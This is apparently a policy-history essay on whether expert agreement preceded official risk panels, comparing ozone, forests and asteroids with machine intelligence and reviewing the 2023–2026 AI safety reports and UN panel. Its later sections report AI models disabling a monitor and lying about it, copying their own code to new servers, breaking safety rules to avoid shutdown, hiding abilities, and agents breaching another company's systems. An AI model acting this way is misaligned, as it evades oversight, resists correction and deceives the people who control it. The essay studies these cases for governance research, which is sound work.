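When governments met in Montreal, researchers had not firmly established that the ozone layer was thinning anywhere outside Antarctica, and nobody had proved what caused the Antarctic hole. But everyone accepted that a thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light through, that this light causes skin cancer, and that no country could protect its own share of the layer.

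By the 1990s, UN surveys had measured forest loss, imperfectly, in most of the world, and its main causes, such as clearing land for farms, were known. Much less was known about how it affected people in other countries. Governments discussed a forest convention from 1990 to 2000 but ended up with a UN forum and no treaty. The evidence and the outcome were similar for coral reefs, another of Dimitrov's cases.

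His explanation is that a government has to work out what a treaty is worth to it. Suppose joining costs a country $1 billion. If the harm it would avoid is between $3 billion and $5 billion, it should join, wherever in that range the true figure lies. If the harm is between zero and $5 billion, it can't tell whether to join, and the side that would rather not pay usually gets its way. Better maps of the damage in other countries don't help it decide.

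The forest talks also failed for other reasons. Forests stand on the territory of particular states, which regard them as theirs to use, while nobody owns the stratosphere. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, which also covers ozone, climate and forests, argues that national interests and sovereignty matter as much as knowledge of a common good. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas millions of people clear land. With so few cases, it's impossible to say how much each difference contributed. Nuclear winter is also a problem for Dimitrov's argument. The harm to other countries was the best-supported part of the science, but no agreement followed, so knowledge of cross-border consequences is clearly not enough, though it may be necessary.

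Here is how machine intelligence before 2010 compares:

| | Extent | Causes | Cross-border consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985–87 | Poorly known | Mechanism known, cause of the hole disputed | Well known | Treaty |
| Forests, 1990–2000 | Fairly well known | Well known | Poorly known | No treaty |
| Machine intelligence, before 2010 | Nothing to measure yet | Partly known, from small programs | Asserted, without evidence | No talks |

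The lack of evidence on the extent of AI risk is less damaging than it looks. No machine had escaped anyone's control, but governments acted on ozone when it had hardly thinned anywhere that people lived. If Dimitrov is right, the lack of an AI equivalent to Keeling's record of rising carbon dioxide was not the most important factor.

The evidence about the causes of AI risk was stronger than most officials would have guessed. In cases like the simulated cyclist and Eurisko, programs had defeated the purpose of their instructions. But only argument connected these cases to a machine that resists correction in the real world.

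The last column of knowledge decides the matter. A machine able to overpower its makers would not stop at a border, as advocates could point out, but that only describes what would happen *if* such a machine existed. The ozone warnings also depended on an "if", but there was evidence for what would follow. Doctors saw more skin cancer in people who had spent more time in the sun, so they knew what extra ultraviolet light does, and the models gave at least a rough range for how much extra there would be. For AI, Moravec's extinct marsupials were about the closest thing to a case, and they were an analogy. The forecasts ran from human extinction to unprecedented prosperity, sometimes on the same page, which is an extreme form of the "between nothing and $5 billion" problem.

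Governments have acted on small probabilities when the stakes were large. They paid to search for asteroids that had only about one chance in 5,000 of hitting Earth in a given century. A defender of an early AI panel might argue that the stakes were likewise so large that even a small probability justified a treaty. But governments had a probability estimate for asteroids, and they were asked to pay for telescopes and a mailing list, not to restrict an industry.

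### What can stand in for agreement

In all four cases experts disagreed when the official work began, and in all four something else made up for it.

| Risk | Visible event | Known mechanism | Something to count | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Fishing boat, 1954 | Yes | Radiation doses | Committee, from 1955 |
| Ozone | Antarctic hole, 1985 | Yes | CFC production | Convention and protocol |
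| Nuclear winter | None | Yes | Warheads | None after 1988 |
| Asteroids | Jupiter, 1994; Chelyabinsk, 2013 | Yes | Asteroids | Warning network |
| Machine intelligence, before 2010 | None that did serious harm | Partly | Nothing that anyone had agreed on | None |

Official bodies seem to require, or nearly require, a known mechanism before they study a risk. Every risk that got an official study had one, and experts disagreed about quantities, such as the harm from a small dose, the percentage of ozone lost, the tonnes of smoke or the date of the next impact. Such disagreements suit an official body because it can publish a range and promise to narrow it. AI researchers disagreed about the more basic questions of whether the feared kind of AI would ever exist and, if so, whether it would be dangerous.

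A visible event seems to turn a study into a commitment. I wouldn't rely heavily on this pattern, because it comes from only five cases, one of which had no official body. Still, nuclear winter had a mechanism, a count and a unanimous report, and lacked only a visible event. The public events in AI before 2010 were mostly triumphs. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov made people uneasy, but nobody was hurt.

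Scientists can sometimes start collecting data on a risk, even though they can't arrange an event that draws attention to it. Astronomers had no list of near-Earth asteroids useful for estimating the danger until they set out to make one, which took funding more than brilliance. A register of programs that met their goals in unintended ways would have given an AI committee a reason to meet each year, as fallout readings did for UNSCEAR.

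The fallout committee was set up within two years after an accident, but for ozone and asteroids the official process was already running when the event came. For ozone this clearly saved time, because news of the hole came eight weeks after governments had agreed to keep negotiating. This is the best argument for setting up a modest body early. It is weaker for AI because the wait would have been so long. A committee founded in 1973 would have to have lasted through two AI winters and several decades in which nothing alarming happened, and the UN lost interest in nuclear winter within two years of its experts' report.

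## What would a panel on machine intelligence have reported in 1973, 1988 or 2008?

A panel founded decades before machine intelligence alarmed the public would still have had to publish a report, and its findings would have depended on who its members were, what research they could read and how they had to reach agreement. Each of the three scenarios below changes one historical event but keeps the opinions AI researchers actually held. The imagined panels' hosts, members and findings are inferred from real meetings, polls and rules of procedure.

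### 1973: one more question in a letter

The smallest change to history would be to add a question about machines that learn and make decisions to the UN's study of computers and human rights, which the Secretariat finished in 1974. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General asked governments for information and also wrote to UNESCO and three other agencies in December 1972 and to non-governmental organisations in January 1973. The question could have gone in one of those letters.

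The Secretariat would still have been the host, and it could have consulted people who had already considered the question. In June 1972 Donald Michie, the Edinburgh AI pioneer, had brought nine other men to Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. They included McCarthy and researchers from universities, IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The only member from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The group listed dangers including the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, city networks that disregard human values, tools for political "megalomaniacs" and cut-throat competition between countries.

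*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, described how people might lose control of computer networks. Cities would link the computers that run their telephones, sewage, traffic, police and banks, because ordinary engineering was already heading that way. The networks would later gain the ability to plan and decide, probably from work on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers would then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Michie suggested auditing computer programs, writing programs that analyse other programs, and teaching people how to use intelligent systems. An official could have read the paper almost a year before the Secretariat published its study.

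The article also reports that in 1972 the 67 computer scientists, who mostly expected to wait 20 years or more for human-level AI, were asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", but, more surprisingly, most of the rest called it "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie does not give the number who answered this question, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* warns that he says little about his methods.

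The men at Villa Serbelloni nevertheless signed a muted conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell thinks this was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to their funding. Michie's early plans, in 1971, were all about threats to humanity. By the time of the meeting he had added benefits, and he knew that Lighthill's report would soon turn funding away from his laboratory. The timing suggests Powell may be right, but Balfour, who had no research grant to protect, also doubted that the time was right. McCarthy seems to have wanted to wait because he was optimistic and expected AI itself to help people foresee the results of their policies.

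The Secretariat wrote its own text, mostly from published literature, and included worries it came across even when there was little evidence for them. It would probably have repeated the group's list of dangers, quoted the poll, added that the researchers thought it too early to act, and recommended that a person must always answer for a machine's decisions. Of the three versions, this would probably have come closest to a warning, because no committee had to agree on the wording. The report would then have gone to a Commission on Human Rights that was losing interest in the dangers of technology.

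Michie had some access to politicians. He invited Shirley Williams, a member of the British cabinet from 1974, to a follow-up conference in Greece, which he tried to arrange for 1974, 1975 and 1976 but never managed to hold. Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for continuing. A UN letter could not have made them keen, though it might have given them a reason to meet again. Michie also raised the social implications of AI at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977.

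### 1988: a panel on the climate model

The second version supposes that the governments setting up the IPCC also create a similar body for advanced computing. Several were spending heavily on expert systems because they feared Japanese competition, and each wanted to know what the others were getting for their money. That would have given them a reason to create the body even if they weren't worried about intelligent machines.

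Finding a host in 1988 would have been harder than it was for climate, because no agency did for computers what the WMO did for weather. The United States and Britain had left UNESCO a few years earlier. UNIDO had studied expert systems, but on behalf of poorer countries. The host would probably have been the OECD, whose members paid for much of the world's AI research, although an OECD panel would have left out the Soviet Union.

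One small country or one persistent official could quite easily have added a clause on loss of control to an AI panel's terms of reference. Agrawala describes how Malta introduced a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly weeks before the IPCC first met, asking the panel to consider legal instruments and elements for a future convention as well as the science. The IPCC gave this work to its group on responses. The panel's wide scope also owed something to N. Sundararaman, a WMO official who had worked on a broad American assessment in the early 1970s and thought that was the right approach.

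Governments would have had more influence over the choice of experts. Before the IPCC first met, they had settled which countries would lead its three working groups. Britain led the group on science and the Soviet Union led the group on impacts, both under veterans of the WMO. The United States led the group on responses and appointed a State Department official to chair it. By analogy, managers of national research programmes and civil servants from trade and industry ministries would have led an AI panel. The American nominee might well have been Jacob Schwartz, who accepted much of Good's argument but was cutting the Pentagon's AI budget.

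The panel would have had more to read than the Secretariat did in 1973. It could have used the chess ratings, Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power, Lenat's account of Eurisko, and Good's and Minsky's warnings. It would also have had thirty years of failed predictions. The early researchers did not know how people think, but most believed they would find out within years, according to a passage quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*. An assessor aware of this record would have hesitated to sign a new forecast.

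The timing would also have been bad. The IPCC took 21 months from its first meeting to its first report. An AI panel on the same schedule would have started while companies were still buying expert systems and reported in 1990, when sponsors had lost patience with the technology. It would probably have written at length about jobs, trade, legal liability and unreliable software. A short passage would have called machines escaping human control conceivable but too remote to plan for. The panel might also have forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion before 2000. Deep Blue's win in 1997 would then have improved the panel's reputation, but it would have added no information about loss of control.

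### 2008: the researchers' panel goes abroad

The first of the four steps is easy to imagine for 2008, because the AAAI had already asked its own panel to consider loss of control. In this scenario Horvitz, its president, would also have invited AI societies in other countries to take part and looked for an international sponsor. A plausible one is the InterAcademy Council, through which national academies of science advised the UN and other organisations. The panel would have been international but not intergovernmental, because its members would have been scientists and no government would have had to respond to it.

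More Europeans and Asians would have joined the two dozen mostly American researchers. Nothing suggests they would have been much more worried, so the panel's main finding would probably have been the same scepticism. But an academies' report would normally go to outside reviewers, who would have asked the panel for its reasons. The report would probably also have included a separate paragraph on McAllester's disagreement.

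Such a panel might also have taken a poll. Bruce Klein, an enthusiast, ran an informal one in August 2007 on when machines would surpass people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Müller and Bostrom, reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents put the chance that such machines would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI that Müller organised, and its members may have found the question more reasonable than most engineers would. Even if the figure is far too high for the whole field, it is hard to reconcile with the simple reassurance that the AAAI's panel wanted to give the public.

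The table compares the three versions on the four steps towards raising concern. Each entry is a judgement about what would probably have happened.

| Step | 1973, UN study | 1988, panel of states | 2008, panel of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject enters a mandate | Likely if one official or delegate asks | Possible, as a clause in a wider study | Yes, as in the real AAAI panel |
| Report treats the risk as open or real | Fairly likely, with the split in opinion quoted | Unlikely, beyond a short passage | Partly, with a dissent beside a sceptical finding |
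| Governments fund research or monitoring | Unlikely | Possible, for reliable software | Possible, for verifying what programs do |
| Governments negotiate | No | No | No |

The second row doesn't improve over time, even though the evidence did. In 1973 the UN Secretariat could simply quote what it found, while the later panels would have had to agree on a text.

### How the rules would have shaped the text

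Governments and organisations nominate experts for the IPCC, and the heads of its working groups choose the writing teams from among them. When the reports are finished, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They do not do this for the full reports, which Agrawala considers much less political as a result.

Line-by-line approval tends to remove unusual claims. Suppose 40 delegations review a summary, and each has a 3 percent chance of insisting that a particular sentence be removed. If they decide independently, the sentence has a 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30 percent, chance of surviving. A bland sentence that each delegation has only a 0.5 percent chance of opposing would survive about 82 percent of the time. The real odds are better, because delegates bargain and the scientists can defend their wording.

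Delegates might not have fought over a report on AI. Oil exporters watched every line about climate because it could cost them money, but a sentence about runaway computers in 1990 would not have threatened any country's exports. For an AI panel, the choice of authors would probably have mattered more than the approval of the text.

There is also some evidence that scientists understate risks before any government gets involved. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared the IPCC's projections with later measurements. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and call this "erring on the side of least drama".

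Their most detailed example is the IPCC's 2007 report. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than computer models predicted. If the whole sheet broke up, the sea would rise by several metres over centuries or longer. The IPCC's authors had four options:

1. Use the faulty models and add a warning about them.
2. Publish rough estimates made by simpler methods.
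3. Present their total as a likely minimum.
4. Leave out any future speeding-up of the ice.

They chose the last and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a note about what the range left out. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes the outcome not only to the missing models but also to how the IPCC selected its authors and how they worked together. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more cautious than the individuals in them. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Scientists also remember what happens to people who raise false alarms. In February 1992 NASA scientists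 warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic. A mild late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf.

Several things weaken this case. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and the scientists who wrote the 2007 chapter say they made the best judgement they could with the information available. An essay by Jamieson, Oppenheimer and Oreskes, recommended in *The Learned Conservatism of Climate Scientists* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019), argues that climate scientists are too conservative. It adds little independent support, because Oppenheimer and Oreskes also wrote the 2013 study with two other scholars.

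In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) is not convinced that scientists have a general fear of drama. He points out that many make dramatic predictions, and that some, such as forecasts of the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, were badly wrong. He thinks the examples given as evidence of such a fear show a preference for things scientists can calculate over things they can only describe. Stefan Rahmstorf, also a climate scientist, replied that writing by consensus probably still favours whatever most participants can accept.

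A later episode supports Schmidt's caution by showing that assessors can overstate a risk as well as understate it. The IPCC eventually included an extreme projection of Antarctic ice loss, but a Dartmouth College team found that the rapid collapse behind it was highly unlikely this century (SciTechDaily, *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”*, 2024).

Schmidt's explanation is at least as discouraging for an AI panel as the one he rejects. If assessors favour what they can calculate, the ice sheet assessment left out one term of a sum whose other terms were sound. An AI panel would have had no sound terms for loss of control. It would have had no model to present with a warning, no total to call a minimum, and only rough estimates that differed by factors of millions, so it would have had to leave the risk out.

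A panel that gives no estimate of a risk can end up reassuring its readers. Imagine 20 members with opinions like those in Michie's poll. Ten put the risk of an eventual takeover by machines at 1 percent, eight at 20 percent and two at 90 percent. These figures are invented, because the poll's respondents answered in words. The average of the 20 estimates is 17.5 percent, but the only range all 20 would sign is 1 to 90 percent. Nobody would print a range that wide, so the panel writes that members held differing views and gives no number. Readers who then see firm figures for jobs and trade will tend to count the missing figure as zero.

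A consensus rule doesn't force this result. The UN's radiation committee faced a similar split in 1958 and published both estimates that assumed a safe dose and estimates that didn't. An AI panel could have printed the poll beside its conclusion, and a careful chair would have insisted on it. The IPCC's later review system would also have helped. For the 1995 report, about 700 experts from 58 countries read drafts from the impacts group, and officials checked how the authors handled their comments. Under such a system, Good or Minsky might have objected to a bland chapter on loss of control, and someone would have had to respond. In 1990, however, the IPCC still let its working groups decide how to handle review.

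### The value of a dull report

All three imagined reports are fairly dull, but they could still have been worth having if the panel had kept meeting, because it would have left four things behind.

One is a network, which Michie had begun to assemble but could not keep together. After Serbelloni he asked for £4,000, then worth about $10,000, to study the subject for two years with the same group and some extra witnesses. Adjusted for inflation, the IPCC's 1989 spending on travel for experts from developing countries would have paid for that study about nine times over. A host with a regular budget could easily have afforded it.

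A panel could also have produced agreed definitions. In 2009 some members of the AAAI panel were asking for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", 44 years after Good had described it. The request was reasonable, and a working group with a deadline could have met it in the 1970s, since defining the term required no new machines.

A panel could have tracked changes in expert opinion by asking the same kinds of researcher the same question every five years from 1973. Michie gave the Serbelloni group his questionnaire on both the first and the last day, which is a good way to find out whether discussion changes people's minds. Müller and Bostrom asked a comparable question forty years later, but in different words and of different people, so the two polls can't show whether opinion had changed. A regular poll would not have measured the danger itself, but if the share of "substantial"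 answers had grown, officials would have had a reason to ask why.

A panel would also have kept machine intelligence on the agenda. One founded in 2008 with a five-year cycle would have been preparing its second report around 2013, just as machine learning began to improve quickly, and would not have needed anyone's permission to return to the subject.

The harm of official reassurance has to be weighed against these benefits. The AAAI's panel doubted the risk, and Horvitz and Selman reported that one group also wanted to turn people's attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Advice like that would have been much easier for a ministry to quote if it had come from the UN or OECD. Anyone who raised the subject afterwards could have been told that governments had already examined it. Much the same happened to American machine translation after ALPAC, the translation committee,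 reported in 1966.

Climate is a more encouraging precedent. The US academy's cautious 1983 report, which Agrawala sums up as "wait and see", did not stop the scientists at Villach from urging action two years later. The difference seems to be that climate scientists kept publishing and other agencies kept assessing, whereas sponsors stopped funding machine translation, including most of the work that might have overturned ALPAC's judgement.

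Research on loss of control had no funding before 2000, so a sceptical report could hardly have cut it. The report would have damaged the standing of people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were already being ridiculed. The damage might have been worse after 2010, when senior researchers began to change their minds, because those who had not could have cited the official verdict.

A small body that met every few years would probably have done some good on balance, even if its first two or three reports were dismissive, because it could have changed its position later. Former sceptics can be persuasive, as Thomas Malone was at Villach. A single report from a panel that then disbanded would probably have done slight harm. Whether the panel kept meeting matters more than the date of its first report, and this counts against the 2008 version in particular, since the real panel never produced its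 final report.

### Paying for the missing research

The best argument for an early host organisation is that it might have added to the evidence. A panel that could only review existing research would have found little, but some hosts also commission new work, as UNEP did before the Villach conference.

Official studies have occasionally established a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) cites the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Few reactors had operated for long, so engineers could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones. The study instead broke a meltdown into smaller failures that engineers could count, such as broken pumps and valves, and combined their probabilities. It was the first large-scale use of the technique.

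For example, if a main pump fails once in 100 years and the backup fails to start one time in 50, both fail together about once in 5,000 years. If a burst pipe causes the same accident once in 20,000 years, the accident's total frequency is 1/5,000 + 1/20,000 per year, or once in 4,000 years. This estimate omits any failure that nobody listed, and it assumes that the pumps fail independently. A flood that disables both would make the true risk much higher.

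A host agency could have asked for a similar probability estimate for machine intelligence, but it would probably have been disappointed. Reactor engineers had a known design to analyse, which nobody in 1975 had for an intelligent machine. Safeguards are also less likely to fail independently, because a machine clever enough to defeat one may well defeat the next. Fifty-one years after the reactor study, Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found that the field still had no agreed best method for modelling AI risk. They write that most work on catastrophic risk remains qualitative. If governments and companies with real systems to study have not produced a trusted probability by 2026, a UN agency with a small grant in the 1970s would not have done so.

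The panel could have funded more modest work on the parts of the argument that were cheap to study. It could have paid for a register of programs that met their goals in unintended ways and, by about 1990, for tests of whether a simple learning program avoids being switched off.

The record suggests that even sceptical experts would have recommended spending on research. In 1972 the Serbelloni group thought it too early to act, but proposed research on programs that can understand other programs. In 2009 the AAAI panel thought loss of control unlikely, but made a similar proposal for research on understanding and verifying everything a complex program might do. Neither group had a budget to pay for the research.

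A host organisation would still have needed someone inside it who wanted the work done. Tolba spent UNEP's money on climate because he hoped for a treaty. Michie is the nearest equivalent for machine intelligence in the 1970s, and he had to raise funds for each meeting while defending his own laboratory. With a modest post at UNESCO or the OECD, he might have kept a research programme going for a decade. It is much harder to say whether the programme would have survived his retirement.

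## Did scientific agreement come before the AI panels founded since 2023?

Governments have twice asked scientists to assess the risks of AI. In November 2023 they commissioned a report from a group of experts led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a standing panel. If official bodies come after scientific agreement, AI researchers should have agreed on the risks before those dates. Many had by then given up the scepticism of the AAAI's 2009 panel, but they had not agreed on another view.

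### Why researchers changed their minds

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest to label photographs. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Given five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the next best entry.

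Bart Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, looked back on it about five years later in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk. He recalled that the members had seen no urgent need to act and had found the warnings from outside AI alarmist. By the time of the talk, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed methods of reasoning, search and planning that assumed the machine would be told what was around it. Even Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could apply those older methods to the real world. He also pointed to the money and engineers that Google, Facebook and Baidu were putting into the field.

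Selman admitted that researchers had not expected neural networks to succeed. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had abandoned them. The networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, which Selman took as support for Moravec's view that progress depends on hardware. A panel of recognised experts in 1988 or 2008 would therefore have included many people who had given up on the method that later worked. Selman also doubted that machines would soon manage common sense. His test was to ask what "it" refers to in a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely.

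Selman did not count the researchers who had changed their minds, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce such risks, published his slides. But he had helped to put the earlier view on record, which makes him a better witness to the change than someone who had been worried all along. He wrote that more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but that there was "no consensus" on what to do about it. Biologists in 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but it would be much harder to restrict the technologies inside them, such as face recognition, which already existed. He thought it more promising to add safeguards, such as a separate AI module that monitors a running system.

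In January 2015 the same institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hinton, Bengio, Selman and Horvitz signed it, as did the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The subject had become respectable, but the letter was mild and asked for research similar to what the 2009 panel had proposed, so a researcher could sign it while thinking loss of control very unlikely.

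### What experts thought in 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several hundred AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that argues for halting the race to build such systems, reproduces the statement. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In the climate dispute, by contrast, oil companies had not led the warnings. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and thought such fears misplaced.

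Surveys are better evidence of agreement than signatures, which show that some eminent people are worried but not how many others disagree. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, receiving 352 responses in 2016 and 2,778 in the autumn of 2023. The year by which respondents thought it as likely as not that machines would outperform people at every task moved from about 2061 to 2047, but the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent both times.

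Opinions in the 2023 survey also varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the results of one question, on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Ten imaginary researchers who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 79 percent would produce the same median and mean. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

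By 1980, climate scientists had agreed on a range of warming whose highest value was three times its lowest. AI researchers had no comparable agreement about risk in 2023. Their answers to a poll that year look more like those in Donald Michie's 1972 poll, which were split between "negligible" and "substantial" on the risk of a machine takeover. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and Michie's sample was tiny, but the two polls give no evidence that experts were closer to agreement on the danger in 2023 than in 1972.

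Both polls are partial samples. Most of the researchers Grace's team invited in 2023 did not reply, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a very similar question before the speakers began.

Experts came closer to agreeing that the subject deserved attention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Those who had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the modern name for the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, were notably less worried.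 The paper suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. If so, a panel could have changed opinions by circulating them. But the scepticism may also have come first, since people who dismiss the subject are unlikely to learn its vocabulary.

### The report ordered at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 ministers from 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park. In their declaration they listed "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI, and they asked for a scientific report. So governments put loss of control on their agenda before any official assessment had recommended it.

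The British government commissioned the report and chose Bengio to chair it. He had signed the extinction statement and put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent that year, four times the median researcher's answer, so a sceptic could fairly have complained about the choice. The organisers set up an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, which gave some protection against bias. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, by Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024), had 75 contributors and reported that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

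The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that some experts thought loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the necessary abilities. Researchers who met in Singapore copied this account of the disagreement into *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors, who still found that opinion "varies greatly".

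This is roughly what a careful chair could have done with a divided panel in 1973 or 2009. Bengio and colleagues also explained that experts disagreed because they had different views on what AI systems would be able to do, whether the systems would tend to use those abilities against people, and what access people would give them. Researchers can study each question separately, which is more useful to an official than a single disputed probability.

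The 2026 edition could draw on experiments that earlier assessors did not have. In one, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what it had done. In another, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot, much as the neural network in Yudkowsky's possibly apocryphal story learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks. In at least one laboratory study, models also copied what they took to be their own code to new servers. Bengio and colleagues stressed that when models do such things, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

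The International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Like the IPCC's reports, it made no policy recommendations. Its writers had full discretion over the content, including the summary, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

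### The UN panel

In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly created one on 26 August 2025. Governments had already read, in an official report that many of them had helped to guide, that experts disagreed about loss of control over AI. They went ahead anyway, which is strong evidence that disagreement need not prevent the founding of a panel.

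The panel is not an intergovernmental body like the IPCC, though an intergovernmental organisation hosts it. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who are scientists and other experts, but they serve in a personal capacity and the UN does not approve their findings. They are not allowed to study military uses of AI. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report four months later, on 1 July, whereas the IPCC took 21 months to publish its first report.

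In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) told governments that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that AI systems in laboratories had already broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. It said that the risk of losing control grows as AI systems get more freedom to act, and that overseers cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities. The members affirmed "broad" agreement with the findings but did not have to endorse every point. This looser rule probably helped them finish quickly, but it also makes it harder to tell who doubted what, because their passage on loss of control leaves out the split in expert opinion that Bengio and colleagues had described.

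The two assessments are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, two of its other members were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Bert Bolin similarly carried conclusions from one climate body to the next. The overlap is efficient, but an official who treats the two assessments as separate confirmations would be counting some of the same people twice.

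| Body | What experts broadly agreed on when it began | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1988 | How much warming to expect from doubled carbon dioxide | Impacts and responses |
| AAAI panel, 2008 | Human-level AI was not close | Little, though McAllester dissented |
| AI safety report, 2023 | AI was improving fast and its safety needed research | Whether loss of control was plausible |
| UN panel, 2025 | Current systems could not yet escape control for good | How likely future systems were to do so |

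### Have governments behaved differently?

The concern at Bletchley came before the reports, so they cannot have created it, but they have given officials a common text to work from. In February, for example, Singapore's digital minister discussed the 2026 safety report with Bengio and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). In July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the panel's findings to tell governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Days later the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with the preliminary report as its scientific starting point. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments have only partly moved from funding research to negotiating with one another.

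In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

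The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. The AAAI's panel had faced a similar uncertainty in 2009, and some of its members had proposed reassuring the public. Both the evidence and the way experts presented their uncertainty had changed since then.

Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. He began with what the agents had done (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* also credits recent incidents with intensifying the discussion. The breach probably did far more than any report to get governments' attention, as the ozone hole had in 1985. The panel contributed by already having members, a secretariat and permission to write briefs, so an official assessment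 could follow within weeks or months without waiting for a new resolution.

None of this has brought the main powers together. A July briefing by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, described a widening divide between the United States and China at that summer's AI summits. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading models.

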